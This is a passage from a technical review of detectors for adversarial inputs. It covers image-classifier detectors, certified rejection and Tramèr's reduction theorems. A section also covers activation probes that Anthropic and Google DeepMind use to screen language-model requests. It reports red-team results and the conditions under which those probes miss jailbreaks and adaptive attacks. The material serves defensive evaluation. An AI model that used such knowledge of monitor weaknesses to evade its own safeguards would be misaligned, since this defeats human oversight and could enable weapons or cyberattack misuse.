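The distances support this explanation. Changing every color value in an image by 8/255 gives an L2 change of about 1.74, roughly a third of the 5.06 that the designers' attack needed on average. The two tests may have used different CIFAR-10 classifiers, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the designers' attack missed many adversarial images much closer to the originals.

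### Does reading more layers constrain the attacker?

Reading more layers probably constrains an attacker somewhat, but much less than one might expect. An attacker can compute gradients through many layers as easily as through one. The detector also reduces everything it reads to one decision, so an attacker only has to change that decision and does not have to restore thousands of activations to their normal values.

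To evade four observers, an attacker needs a small step that makes a wrong class more likely and lowers all four observers' scores. That is five conditions on 3,072 color values. To a first approximation, such a step exists unless the gradients conflict exactly, for example because two of them point in opposite directions. The voting rule makes the task even easier, since the attack can succeed while one of the four observers still flags the image.

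A step that has to satisfy five conditions makes less progress on each than a step devoted to one, so each added condition may force the attacker to use a larger perturbation. Dense-Layer Analysis stopped 17% of selective attacks at ε = 0.01 but none at ε = 8/255. More outputs also give a badly designed attack more ways to waste its perturbation budget, so a detector that reads many layers can look much stronger than it is.

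### Predicting late layers from early ones

Newer detectors learn what normal activations look like without training on adversarial images, which avoids the earlier detectors' poor transfer between attacks. Like the observer networks, *Universal and Efficient Detection of Adversarial Data* (Mumcu and Yilmaz, 2025) starts from the idea that a perturbation grows as it passes through the network, so early layers should change less than late ones.

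Their method, layer regression, works in four steps:

1. Pick three layers of the classifier and take the middle 60% of each one's activations.
2. Join the three slices and feed them to a small network with two hidden layers.
3. Train this network on clean images to predict the activations just before the classifier's output.
4. For a new image, use the squared error of the prediction as the detection score.

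For a clean image, the early layers should predict the late ones with little error. For an adversarial image, the late activations change much more than the early ones would suggest. An earlier version of the paper presents this difference as a theorem, but the 2025 version calls it a conjecture. Either way, it describes what attacks tend to do, and an attacker who knows about the detector can try to change the early activations too, so that they predict the altered late ones.

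Mumcu and Yilmaz tested layer regression on six classifiers, including three transformers, with seven fixed attacks. Its average AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.64 for the best of six other methods that need little computation. The clean test set contained only images that the classifier labeled correctly, so the AUC doesn't account for false alarms on clean images that are hard to classify. Layer regression took 0.0004 seconds per image, while a similarly accurate detector that relies on an image-generating model took about 3 seconds. Mumcu and Yilmaz describe their method as 1.3 million times faster, but these timings give a factor of about 7,500.

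The adaptive test was much smaller. It used one transformer and a 200-step attack that raised the classifier's loss and lowered the detector's, with equal weights. The AUC fell to about 0.80. The table shows the results for different budgets on the 0–255 scale.

| Budget | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The attack did slightly worse with a budget of 128 than with a budget of 8, even though 128 is enough to turn any photograph into a uniform gray square. As with RADAR, this means the attack is missing adversarial images. The attack also gives its two losses fixed, equal weights, and objectives of this kind lead to perturbation waste.

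Mumcu and Yilmaz join the slices in random order when the detector is in use, so that an attacker cannot be sure what the small network will receive. But three slices have only six possible orders, so an attacker could add up the detector's losses for all six, much as Carlini and Wagner did for several random draws of dropout. Mumcu and Yilmaz call for further research on adaptive attacks.

### Looking for a few abrupt changes

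Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, predict in the opposite direction. They assume that an attack disturbs most layers only a little and causes large jumps at a few of them. Small networks, trained on clean images, reconstruct each earlier layer's activations from the last hidden layer. If eₖ is the reconstruction error at layer k and there are m such layers, the recovery score is

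(log m − H) · log(average of the eₖ)

where H is the entropy of the errors after a softmax turns them into shares. If the errors are equal, H = log m and the score is zero. If one layer has nearly all the error, H is close to zero and the first factor reaches its maximum. The score is therefore high when the errors are both large and concentrated in a few layers.

This score cannot cover the classifier's output, because there is no later layer to reconstruct it from. For the output, Yun and colleagues apply up to six slight, learned transformations to the image and compare the change in the prediction with the change in the hidden activations. An image just across a class boundary should show a large change in prediction for a small change in activations.

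They convert each of the two scores to a standard normal scale, based on its distribution for clean images, and add the squares. Because of the squaring, a score far below normal counts as much as one equally far above it. An attacker who pushes both scores as low as possible will therefore be caught, and has to aim for typical values instead.

Against fixed attacks, the combined score had an AUC between 0.96 and nearly 1 on CIFAR-10 and between 0.91 and nearly 1 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the added networks have 2.59 million parameters, about one and a half times as many as the classifier, though Yun and colleagues call the computational overhead negligible.

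For the adaptive test they used orthogonal PGD, a stronger attack than PGD on a weighted sum of losses. At a 5% false positive rate, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 75.4% at ε = 0.01 and 33.7% at the usual budget of 8/255, where about two in three attacks succeeded. The best earlier detector in their comparison kept 13.8% at 8/255. The method is therefore an improvement, but these results hardly support the claim that it is "highly robust to adaptive adversarial attacks."

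Even 75.4% may be too high, because Yun and colleagues do not report running the selective attack on their own detector. The same comparison gives Dense-Layer Analysis a robust accuracy of 62.6% at ε = 0.01, which corresponds to the orthogonal attack's success rate of 37.4%, but the selective attack had left it with only 17%. Yun and colleagues acknowledge that an attack might spread its changes over many layers and the output at once, which would violate their central assumption, and they leave such attacks to future work.

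### Testing the attack before trusting the defense

In all these cases, a weak attack made a detector look strong. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) proposed a test that can expose a weak attack without requiring a better one. The test slightly modifies the defended network so that every test image is certain to have an adversarial example within the perturbation budget, then runs the attack on the modified network. If the attack fails there, its failure against the original defense is not evidence of robustness.

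When a defense includes a detector, an attack might pass the test by fooling only the classifier if the detector happens to accept the result. The inverted test addresses this by reversing the detector's verdict. The attack must then find a misclassified image that the original detector would flag, which requires controlling the detector's output as well as the classifier's. If an attack on layer regression or RADAR failed this test, that would settle the doubts about those results, but passing would not prove that the attack finds every adversarial image.

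These worries matter less when nobody is trying to evade the detector. *CONSERVAttack* (2026), for example, uses a detector network as a diagnostic in particle physics. The detector's accuracy on a fixed attack is meaningful in itself there, because no opponent will adapt to it.

### Probes on language models

Developers of large language models now screen requests with detectors that read the model's activations. The model computes activations at every layer for each token, which is a word or part of a word. A probe is a small classifier trained on these activations, typically to flag requests for dangerous information. Since the model computes the activations anyway, the probe adds very little computation.

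The design resembles Metzen and colleagues' detector, but the task differs. A detector for adversarial images has to identify images that the classifier mislabels. A language model may interpret a harmful request correctly and still answer it, so the probe has to detect the content, which remains harmful however someone words it.

There is also no perturbation budget, so an attacker can rewrite a request completely as long as the answer remains useful. That requirement limits attackers somewhat. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that two jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, reduced the model's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. But the loss varies between jailbreaks, and nobody can set it in advance the way they set the perturbation limit ε.

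### Anthropic's probe

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, built a system to detect requests and answers related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its linear probe reads activations from all layers of the model, multiplies each by a learned weight, and adds up the results to get a logit for each token.

The probe has to judge an answer while the model is still writing it, but each training example has only one label for the whole exchange. Two exchanges may begin with the same harmless sentences, and only one may turn harmful later. Ordinary training would push the probe toward a probability of 0.5 on the shared beginning. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the logits over 16 tokens and weight the loss at position t by

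wₜ = exp(zₜ/τ) / Σ exp(zₛ/τ)

where zₜ is the averaged logit, the sum runs over all positions s, and τ is set to 1. A position with a logit of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with a logit of −3. The probe can thus treat the harmless beginning as harmless at almost no cost, while a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange is heavily penalized.

The probe that read all layers missed about 1.4% of attacks in a set of about 7,000 stored exchanges from human red-teamers, people paid to get around the safeguards. Probes that read fewer layers did worse. Cunningham and colleagues set each detector's threshold to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of conversations. But the red-teamers had not written these attacks against the probe, so the result resembles the fixed-attack scores for image detectors and does not show whether extra layers help against an attacker who adapts.

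In the full system, the probe monitors every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a separate language model trained as a classifier. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. Combining them works well because their errors are more independent than those of two separate classifiers.

The table compares four versions of the system. The first classifies prompts and answers separately, the second classifies each answer together with its prompt, the third adds a first-stage classifier that uses less compute, and the fourth replaces that first stage with the probe. A high-risk vulnerability is a jailbreak that gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

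| System | Computing cost, relative to the first | Share of real traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One classifier for the exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The clearest gain is reduced computation, since only about 5.5% of traffic reached the second stage during a month-long trial on real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The system recorded its decisions without acting on them, and would have refused one request in 2,000. Some of those requests may have been harmful, so the false positive rate is at most slightly above 0.05%, about a hundredth of the 5% that many image papers allow. The two classifiers in sequence refused even fewer.

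Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found its one high-risk vulnerability after 30 hours, and no jailbreak got the system to answer all eight questions in at least half the detail of an unprotected model. Its vulnerability rate was the lowest of the four systems, but the counts are small. At the two-classifier system's rate, one would expect 1.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, so finding one is weak evidence that the probe made the system more robust. The systems also protected different models, and the questions and payments changed during the work.

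The red-teamers also had no access to the probe's weights or gradients. This was a limited-knowledge attack in Carlini and Wagner's terms, so the results should not be compared with tests in which an attacker differentiates through an image detector.

### Google DeepMind's probes

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used probes that read only one layer, from the middle of the Gemini 2.5 Flash language model, and only the user's input. The probes are meant to detect requests whose answers would help with cyberattacks, which is difficult because such requests closely resemble ordinary programming and security work.

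They found that how a probe combines its scores across tokens mattered a great deal. Gemini accepts inputs of up to about a million tokens, and if a probe averages its scores over all of them, a short harmful request hardly affects the result. If 100 tokens score +10 and 900,000 score −1, the average is still about −0.999. Taking the highest score instead avoids this, but then one misleading token is enough to cause a false alarm. If one token in a million were misleading, a harmless input of 900,000 tokens would trigger the probe about 59% of the time.

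As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues chose a probe that passes the activations through a small network, computes a weighted average over each window of ten consecutive tokens, and takes the highest average. Several harmful-looking tokens must therefore occur close together to produce a high score. The table compares this probe with a simple averaging probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to act as a classifier.

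| | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **False positives** | | | |
| Ordinary short requests | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Long harmless inputs | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| **Missed attacks** | | | |
| Short requests | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Long inputs | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Conversations of several turns | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
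| Known jailbreaks | 70.48% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Automated red-teaming | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The averaging probe missed almost every attack in long inputs. The selected probe missed 3% of them, although it was trained only on short inputs. Training a probe on long inputs also worked, but cost 22 times as much.

To choose thresholds and compare methods, Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. On this measure, the selected probe's error was 2.64%, close to the language model's 2.04%, and the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Like Anthropic's system, theirs works best in two stages. The probe decides the clear cases and sends the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to the language model. This combination had a lower error than either method alone, though the uncertainty ranges are wide.

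The selected probe did worst on the automated red-teaming prompts, missing 42%. Another language model wrote these in a single attempt, without feedback from the probe, so they are closer to a fixed attack than an adaptive one. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks. Google has nevertheless deployed probes based on this work in versions of Gemini that the public uses, where they can screen traffic with far less compute than a second language model would need.

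## Rejection with guarantees, and how much rejection can gain

A failed attack proves little about a detector. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within the budget can succeed on a given image, so it covers even attacks not yet invented. Such a proof requires an exact definition of what a classifier that can reject inputs must do.

### The requirement

Let f be a classifier that outputs one of N ordinary classes or the adversarial class. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, calls f robust on an image x with correct label y if

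- f(x) = y, so the classifier accepts the clean image and labels it correctly, and
- for every x′ within ε of x, f(x′) is either y or the adversarial class.

Robust accuracy with rejection is the share of images that meet both conditions. Without the condition on clean images, a classifier that rejected everything would score 100%.

Ordinary robust classification is stricter, because it requires f(x′) = y for every x′ within the budget. For example, on MNIST with an L-infinity budget of 0.5, an attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.5, which is enough to turn any image into the same uniform gray. That gray image is within the budget of both a 3 and an 8, so a classifier without a rejection option must get at least one of them wrong, while a classifier with a rejection option can reject the gray image.

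Rejection stops helping once the attacker can turn a clean 3 into a clean 8, because the classifier has to accept both. For digits that are nearly black and white, this takes a change close to 1. In general, if two clean images from different classes are a distance d apart, robustness on both becomes impossible once ε reaches d/2 without rejection, or d with it. Tramèr's theorems contain the same factor of two.

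### Interval bounds

Certifying an image means ruling out every wrong label for every x′ within the budget. Exact methods do not scale to large networks. Interval bound propagation takes less computation. It calculates, layer by layer, a range that is guaranteed to contain each unit's true value.

Each pixel starts with a center, its clean value, and a radius, ε. If a unit has weights wⱼ and bias b, and its inputs have centers cⱼ and radii rⱼ, then

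center = Σ wⱼcⱼ + b

radius = Σ |wⱼ| rⱼ

A ReLU then replaces any negative end of the interval with zero, and the result is the input to the next layer. The whole calculation takes about as long as running the network twice.

This example uses a one-layer classifier for two-pixel images. The clean image has x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.5, and the budget is 0.1.

| Class | Logit | Clean value | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
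| Correct | x₁ | 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| Wrong | x₂ | 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Adversarial | 2x₂ − x₁ + 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.15 to 0.75 |

For the adversarial class, the center is 2 × 0.5 − 0.6 + 0.05 = 0.45 and the radius is 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.3.

Without the adversarial class, this classifier is not robust. If the attacker changes the pixels to 0.5 and 0.6, the wrong class scores 0.6 and the correct one 0.5. The adversarial class scores 0.75, so the full classifier rejects the image.

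Checking one point proves nothing about the others. The three intervals are also inconclusive, because the wrong class can score as high as 0.6, while the other two can score as low as 0.5 and 0.15. But the wrong class scores highest when the second pixel is bright, and the adversarial class scores lowest when it is dark, so these two extremes cannot occur together.

Comparing the classes directly avoids this problem. The correct class scores higher than the wrong class by x₁ − x₂, and the adversarial class scores higher than the wrong class by x₂ − x₁ + 0.05. These two margins average 0.025 whatever the pixels are, so at least one is always positive and the wrong class never has the highest score. The classifier also accepts the clean image and labels it correctly, so it meets both conditions.

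The general method replaces the plain average with a weighted one. For each wrong class k, the verifier looks for a weight η between 0 and 1 such that

η(Z_y − Z_k) + (1 − η)(Z_a − Z_k) ≥ 0

for all values of the last hidden layer within their intervals, where Z_a is the logit of the adversarial class. This is easy to check for a given η, because the expression is linear in the hidden units. Its minimum occurs when every unit with a positive coefficient is at the bottom of its interval and every unit with a negative coefficient is at the top.

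Interval bounds are always valid but often loose, because they ignore how units depend on each other. In the example, x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.1 and 0.3, and x₂ − x₁ lies between −0.3 and 0.1. Their sum is always zero, but a later layer that added them would get an interval from −0.4 to 0.4. The looseness grows with every layer, so the method can fail to certify an image that has no adversarial examples. In practice, people have to train networks specifically for tight bounds.

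### Training a certified adversarial class

Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021), in *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection*, did this for a classifier with one adversarial class. Grosse and colleagues had trained their outlier class on stored adversarial images and had required it to catch them all. Here, an altered image may get either its correct label or the adversarial one, and training uses interval bounds instead of stored attacks. The loss has three parts:

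L = L_robust + λ₁ · L_abstain + λ₂ · L_natural

L_natural is the cross-entropy loss on clean images. L_robust is the loss for the correct label under the worst perturbation within the budget, as in adversarial training. L_abstain also uses the worst perturbation, but takes the smaller of two losses, one for the correct label and one for the adversarial class. If the network gives an altered image a probability of 0.05 for the correct class and 0.90 for the adversarial class, the losses are 3.0 and 0.1, and L_abstain uses 0.1. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ control the balance between accuracy on clean images and robustness.

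Computing the worst perturbation exactly is generally impractical, so adversarial training estimates the worst-case loss with an attack, which the network may learn to defeat without becoming robust. Interval bounds give an estimate that is never below the true worst-case loss, even as training reduces it, so misleading gradients cannot make the network appear more robust than it is.

The table shows CIFAR-10 results collected in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2022). Clean error includes clean images that the classifier rejects. Certified error is the share of images for which the proof fails, so no attack within the budget can succeed more often than that. IBP-CROWN combines interval bounds with tighter linear ones.

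| Method | Clean error, 8/255 | Certified error, 8/255 | Clean error, 16/255 | Certified error, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds, no rejection | 50.51% | 68.44% | 68.97% | 78.12% |
| IBP-CROWN, no rejection | 54.02% | 66.94% | 66.06% | 76.80% |
| One adversarial class | 55.60% | 63.63% | 66.37% | 67.92% |
| Several adversarial classes | 56.72% | 61.45% | 66.25% | 64.57% |
| The same, with a tighter verifier | 56.72% | 57.55% | 66.25% | 62.81% |

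At a budget of 8/255, adding one adversarial class to interval training reduces the certified error by 4.8 percentage points but raises the clean error by 5.1, so it is not clearly an improvement. At 16/255, it reduces the certified error by 10.2 points and the clean error by 2.6. Rejection therefore helps most with large perturbations, where a classifier that can't reject must label images that may be close to several classes.

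Networks with these guarantees make many more errors on clean images and are slow to train. Every network in the table gets about half or more of the clean images wrong, whereas the uncertified CIFAR-10 classifier that Metzen and colleagues protected got fewer than one in ten wrong. The deep CIFAR-10 networks trained for 3,200 epochs, and Baharlouei and colleagues consider larger datasets infeasible even with interval bounds, the fastest method.

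### A certified error below the clean error

With several adversarial classes and a budget of 16/255, the certified error is lower than the clean error. This would be impossible under Tramèr's requirement, because an image that the classifier gets wrong without an attack cannot count as robust.

This happens because the certificate requires only that every point within the budget, including the clean image, gets the correct label or the adversarial one. If the classifier rejects the clean image and all the altered ones, the result is a failure under the clean error but a success under the certified error. With the tighter verifier, the two errors differ by 3.4 points, so at least 3.4% of the test images must be of this kind, and the real number could be much higher.

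The certificates still prove that no attack can get a wrong label accepted on these images. But subtracting the certified error from 100% gives only an upper limit on the share of images that meet both of Tramèr's conditions. For the last row, that limit is 42.45% at 8/255. At 16/255 there is a tighter upper limit of 33.75%, because the classifier labels only that share of clean images correctly.

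### Several adversarial classes, some of them unused

A single adversarial class may be too simple for the region it has to cover, because its logit is a linear function of the last hidden layer. Baharlouei and colleagues illustrate this with one-dimensional data. The clean data cluster around 0, and the adversarial data, which are twice as common, form equal clusters around −10 and 10. A linear detector with one adversarial class can cover only one side, so it misses half of the adversarial data and has a total error of about 34%. With an adversarial class for each side, the error falls to about 0.5%. Grosse and colleagues' logistic regression may have failed on medical data for the same reason.

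The example also shows how an added class can go unused. If training starts with both adversarial classes on the right, a small change to either one does not help it cover the left. Training can then settle in a local minimum where both classes cover the same region. Baharlouei and colleagues call this model degeneracy.

In tests on CIFAR-10 with a shallow network, performance improved as the number of adversarial classes increased from one to four, then declined. It was worse with ten classes than with one, and the network assigned most of the adversarial images to a few of the ten.

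With several adversarial classes, each has its own weight in the certificate's average of the leads, and a class with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing to the proof. Baharlouei and colleagues' remedy is to add a penalty to the training loss whenever a class's average weight over a batch of images falls below a minimum. With this penalty, results were nearly the same for any number of adversarial classes from 4 to 20, so they suggest using as many adversarial classes as ordinary ones.

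An extra layer could merge the adversarial classes into one by taking their highest score. The network's decisions would stay the same, but the interval bounds would become looser. In a toy test on 400 points, the verifier certified 14 points through one of two adversarial classes and failed on 13. With the extra layer and a single adversarial class, it certified 8 through that class and failed on 21.

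Baharlouei and colleagues report improvements of more than 5% on CIFAR-10 over a single adversarial class. In the deep-network results, part of this improvement comes from using β-CROWN as the verifier. With interval bounds for both designs, the certified error falls by 2.2 points at 8/255 and 3.4 points at 16/255. β-CROWN considers the on and off cases of an uncertain ReLU separately. With n uncertain units there can be 2ⁿ cases, so the method is too slow for training, but it can check a finished network. The deep-network table gives no β-CROWN result for the single-class design.

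Another result is hard to reconcile with the certificates. In a separate test at 8/255, PGD succeeded on 60.29% of images against the multi-class network, but the certified error from β-CROWN was 57.55%, and a valid certified error is an upper bound on any attack's success rate. The clean errors also differ slightly between the two tests, at 56.44% and 56.72%, so the tests may have used different networks or counted rejected clean images differently.

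### Training for the worst case without a proof

Adversarial training can also produce a rejection class, without certificates but with much better accuracy on clean images. *Playing it Safe* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) begins with a rule for an adversarially trained classifier that has no adversarial class. The rule rejects any input within a distance γ of a class boundary. It should accept most clean images if they lie far from the boundaries, and reject adversarial images that have only just crossed one.

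They proved how the choice of γ affects both kinds of error. Define an image's signed margin as its distance from the nearest boundary, with a minus sign if the classifier already gets it wrong, and let F(r) be the share of clean images whose margin is at most r. Then

clean error = F(γ)

adversarial error ≤ F(ε − γ)

The clean error follows from the rule, since the system accepts and correctly labels exactly the images with a margin above γ. For the other bound, suppose an attack gets a wrong label accepted. The altered image's signed margin is then below −γ. Moving an image by up to ε can reduce its margin by at most ε, so the clean image must have had a margin below ε − γ.

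A larger γ therefore lowers one limit and raises the other. In *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021) found that this trade-off does not depend on the distance rule. In their model of a two-class problem, any method of rejecting inputs can improve robustness only by worsening performance on unaltered data.

Finding the exact distance to a boundary is infeasible for a deep network, so Laidlaw and Feizi ran an attack on every incoming image and rejected the image if the attack changed its label. This is slow, so they also trained a network with an adversarial class, using Combined Abstention Robustness Learning (CARL).

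One of CARL's losses for an altered image is −log(p_y + p_a), where p_y and p_a are the probabilities of the correct and adversarial classes. Sheikholeslami and colleagues instead use the smaller of −log p_y and −log p_a. If both probabilities are 0.45, this CARL loss is 0.11 and theirs is 0.80, so CARL's stays low even when the network splits its probability between the two acceptable answers. CARL's other loss, the product of −log p_y and −log p_a, also falls to zero when either probability reaches 1.

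Maximizing these losses directly to generate attacks for training led to gradient masking, so Laidlaw and Feizi used attacks based on logits. Some attacks compared the highest wrong class with both the correct and adversarial classes from the start. Others attacked only the correct class at first and turned to the adversarial class later. The first kind tended to find adversarial examples in narrow gaps between the correct region and the rejection region, while the second found them on the far side of the rejection region. Networks trained against only one kind were often weak against the other, so Laidlaw and Feizi alternated at random between the two during training. They also shrank the steps during the first kind of attack to keep it from jumping over the gaps.

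The table shows results on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. The last column gives the share of images that an attack could get accepted with a wrong label. For CARL, an image counts if any of six attacks succeeded. Both CARL rows use the product loss, and λ is the weight of the adversarial loss.

| System | Clean, correct | Clean, rejected | Clean, wrong | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no rejection | 77.1% | 0% | 22.9% | 50.9% |
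| Distance rule, γ = 4/255 | 62.9% | 30.1% | 7.0% | 29.2% |
| Distance rule, γ = 8/255 | 49.7% | 47.7% | 2.6% | 11.7% |
| CARL, λ = 1/2 | 64.4% | 34.3% | 1.3% | 28.2% |
| CARL, λ = 1 | 52.8% | 46.5% | 0.8% | 12.1% |

Rejection lowers the attack success rate from 50.9% to about 29%, but the system also rejects about 30% of clean images. CARL is only slightly better than the distance rule on CIFAR-10, though unlike that rule it does not have to attack every image it receives. CARL improves more on MNIST, where one network cuts the attack success rate from 8.0% to 3.8% with the same 98.4% accuracy on clean images.

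Against one CARL network, no single attack succeeded on more than 30.1% of images, but at least one of the six attacks succeeded on 35.8%. A seventh attack might have raised that figure, whereas a certificate would have set an upper limit on it.

### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Tramèr's theorems show how much a rejection option could gain at best, whatever the design. Suppose that a classifier with rejection, called the detector here, is robust on a picture of a cat at a budget of 8/255. Tramèr uses it to build a classifier without rejection that is robust on the same picture at 4/255. For any input x′, the new classifier works as follows:

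1. Run the detector on x′. If it accepts the image, output its label.
2. If it rejects the image, search all images within 4/255 of x′ for one that it accepts, and output that image's label.
3. If there is no such image, output a random label.

Let x be the clean picture of a cat and x′ an altered copy within 4/255 of it. If the detector accepts x′, the label must be "cat", because the detector never accepts a wrong label within 8/255 of x.

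If the detector rejects x′, the search will always find an accepted image, because x is within 4/255 of x′ and the detector accepts clean images on which it is robust. The search may find another accepted image x″ first, but x″ is within 4/255 of x′ and therefore within 8/255 of x, so the detector labels it "cat" too. On the 0–255 scale, a pixel that is 120 in x can be at most 124 in x′ and 128 in x″.

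The new classifier is thus robust at 4/255 on every image where the detector was robust at 8/255. It also labels clean images at least as accurately as the detector, because it gives the same label whenever the detector accepts an image. The proof holds for any distance measure that satisfies the triangle inequality.

Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. If a code sends each bit three times, the valid messages are 000 and 111. A receiver can detect up to two errors, because two flipped bits never turn one valid message into the other. But it can correct only one error, by choosing the nearest valid message. In this comparison, clean images correspond to valid messages, and searching for an accepted image corresponds to correcting errors.

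### From a robust classifier to a robust detector

The reverse construction starts with an ordinary classifier that is robust on the cat picture at 4/255. The new detector rejects an input unless the classifier gives the same label to every image within 4/255 of it.

The detector accepts the clean picture x as a cat because the classifier labels everything within 4/255 of it "cat". Suppose an attacker alters x by up to 8/255 to get x′. The midpoint m = (x + x′)/2 is within 4/255 of both pictures, so the classifier labels m "cat". If the detector accepts x′, the classifier must give x′ the same label as everything within 4/255 of it, including m, so it labels x′ "cat" too. The detector rejects any x′ that the classifier labels differently, so the detector is robust at 8/255.

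Tramèr states this theorem for any metric, but the proof needs a point halfway between the two images. Such a point exists under the L2 and L-infinity norms, but not under the L0 norm when the images differ in an odd number of pixels.

This construction reduces accuracy on clean images, because the detector also rejects clean images that the classifier labels correctly but not robustly. The resulting clean accuracy equals the classifier's robust accuracy at half the budget. Laidlaw and Feizi's distance rule with γ = ε/2 is the same construction, but with an attack instead of an exhaustive search. Applying it to their adversarially trained classifier reduced clean accuracy from 77.1% to 62.9%.

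A certified classifier can serve as a practical detector without an exhaustive search. The detector accepts an input only if it can prove that the label stays constant nearby. *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) had already described a classifier guaranteed to detect all adversarial examples within its perturbation budget, though it may also flag some clean images. Loose bounds add to the false alarms, because the proof can fail even when the label is constant.

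### What the running time leaves open

Together, the two theorems make robust detection at 8/255 equivalent to robust classification at 4/255, except in running time. This exception is important because, for a deep network, the search for an accepted image is a non-convex optimization problem that no efficient method is guaranteed to solve. The theorems therefore do not rule out a fast detector at 8/255 without an equally fast classifier at 4/255.

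Tramèr argues that this possibility should not reassure anyone who claims a very robust detector. The constructions need no additional training data, and robust classification seems to be limited more by data than by computing power. For one artificial task, earlier work proved that robustness requires more data however much computation is available. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, so the difficulty is generalizing to new ones. Nobody knows how to make a classifier much more robust with extra computation alone.

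This argument is reasonable, but it depends on current knowledge and is not part of the proof. Researchers have constructed artificial problems where robust classification is possible but computationally hard. Tramèr considers these problems unnatural and points out that people easily recognize slightly altered photographs, so some efficient method must exist for natural images.

### Checking published claims

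The theorems give a quick test for a new detector. Suppose a paper reports 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with rejection. Ignoring running time, this implies that 90% is also achievable at 4/255 without rejection. Readers would probably doubt a paper that reported the 4/255 result directly, since the best classifier trained without extra data had reached about 79% at the time, so they have the same reason to doubt the detector result.

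Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors. Most of the papers did not report robust accuracy with rejection, so he estimated a lower limit for it by subtracting the false positive rate, the share of missed attacks and the classifier's ordinary error from 100%. For a CIFAR-10 detector by Raghuram and colleagues, this gave 100 − 20 − 19 − 5 = 56% at an L2 budget of 4. The best classifier he knew of reached 10% robust accuracy at a budget of 2.

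The results claimed for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier more robust than any known at the time. The outlier class of Grosse and colleagues implied 98% accuracy on MNIST at an L-infinity budget of 0.25, compared with 94% for the best classifier, but Carlini and Wagner had already evaded that defense every time. A CIFAR-10 detector by Miller and colleagues implied 75% at an L2 budget of 1.45, compared with 30% for the best classifier. Raghuram and colleagues claimed robustness on MNIST at an L2 budget of 8.9. That is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could often just submit a genuine image of another class.

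None of these papers claimed a breakthrough in robust classification. Tramèr concludes that each paper either made one by accident or overstated its robustness, and he thinks the second is more likely. Most had used only fixed attacks, and he treated the results as estimates of the worst case. If a paper claimed only to detect those attacks, the test does not contradict its results but does show how far they are from general robustness. A claim can also pass the test and still be wrong, because it only has to be no better than the best known classifier.

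The same test casts further doubt on RADAR, whose reported robust accuracy is nearly 100% at 8/255 with a false positive rate of 5%. Even if the protected classifier misclassified 10% of clean images, these results would imply a classifier with about 85% robust accuracy at 4/255. Tramèr's comparison figure of 79% dates from 2021, so the gap may have narrowed since, but RADAR's designers tested only a detector and did not claim any such advance in classification.

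### Certified results against the same yardstick

Certified defenses can be compared more cleanly because their results do not depend on the strength of an attack. Tramèr compared the defense by Sheikholeslami and colleagues, which adds a single adversarial class, with the best certified classifier he knew of, at half the perturbation budget.

| Budget with rejection | Certified, with rejection | Certified classifier at half the budget |
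|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 37% | 39% |
| 16/255 | 32% | 33% |

The certified error of 63.63% corresponds to a certified accuracy of 36.4%, which Tramèr gives as 37%. The two columns agree closely, as expected if rejection doubles the budget a defense can withstand and does little else. Tramèr takes this as support for his view, though he notes that the theorems are less meaningful for certified defenses. Unlimited computation would clearly help certified defenses, because it could certify any robust classifier by checking every point within the budget.

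Two pairs of numbers from one dataset are limited evidence. The detector's results may also be slightly too high for this comparison, because the certificate does not require it to accept clean images. The later networks with several adversarial classes appear to exceed the yardstick, with up to 42.45% at 8/255 and 37.19% at 16/255. But at 16/255, the multi-class network accepts and correctly labels only 33.75% of clean images, so under Tramèr's requirement it can be at most that accurate, less than one point above the 33% in the table. At 8/255, it could be up to 3.5 points ahead, but the published totals do not show how many of the certified images it accepts when clean.

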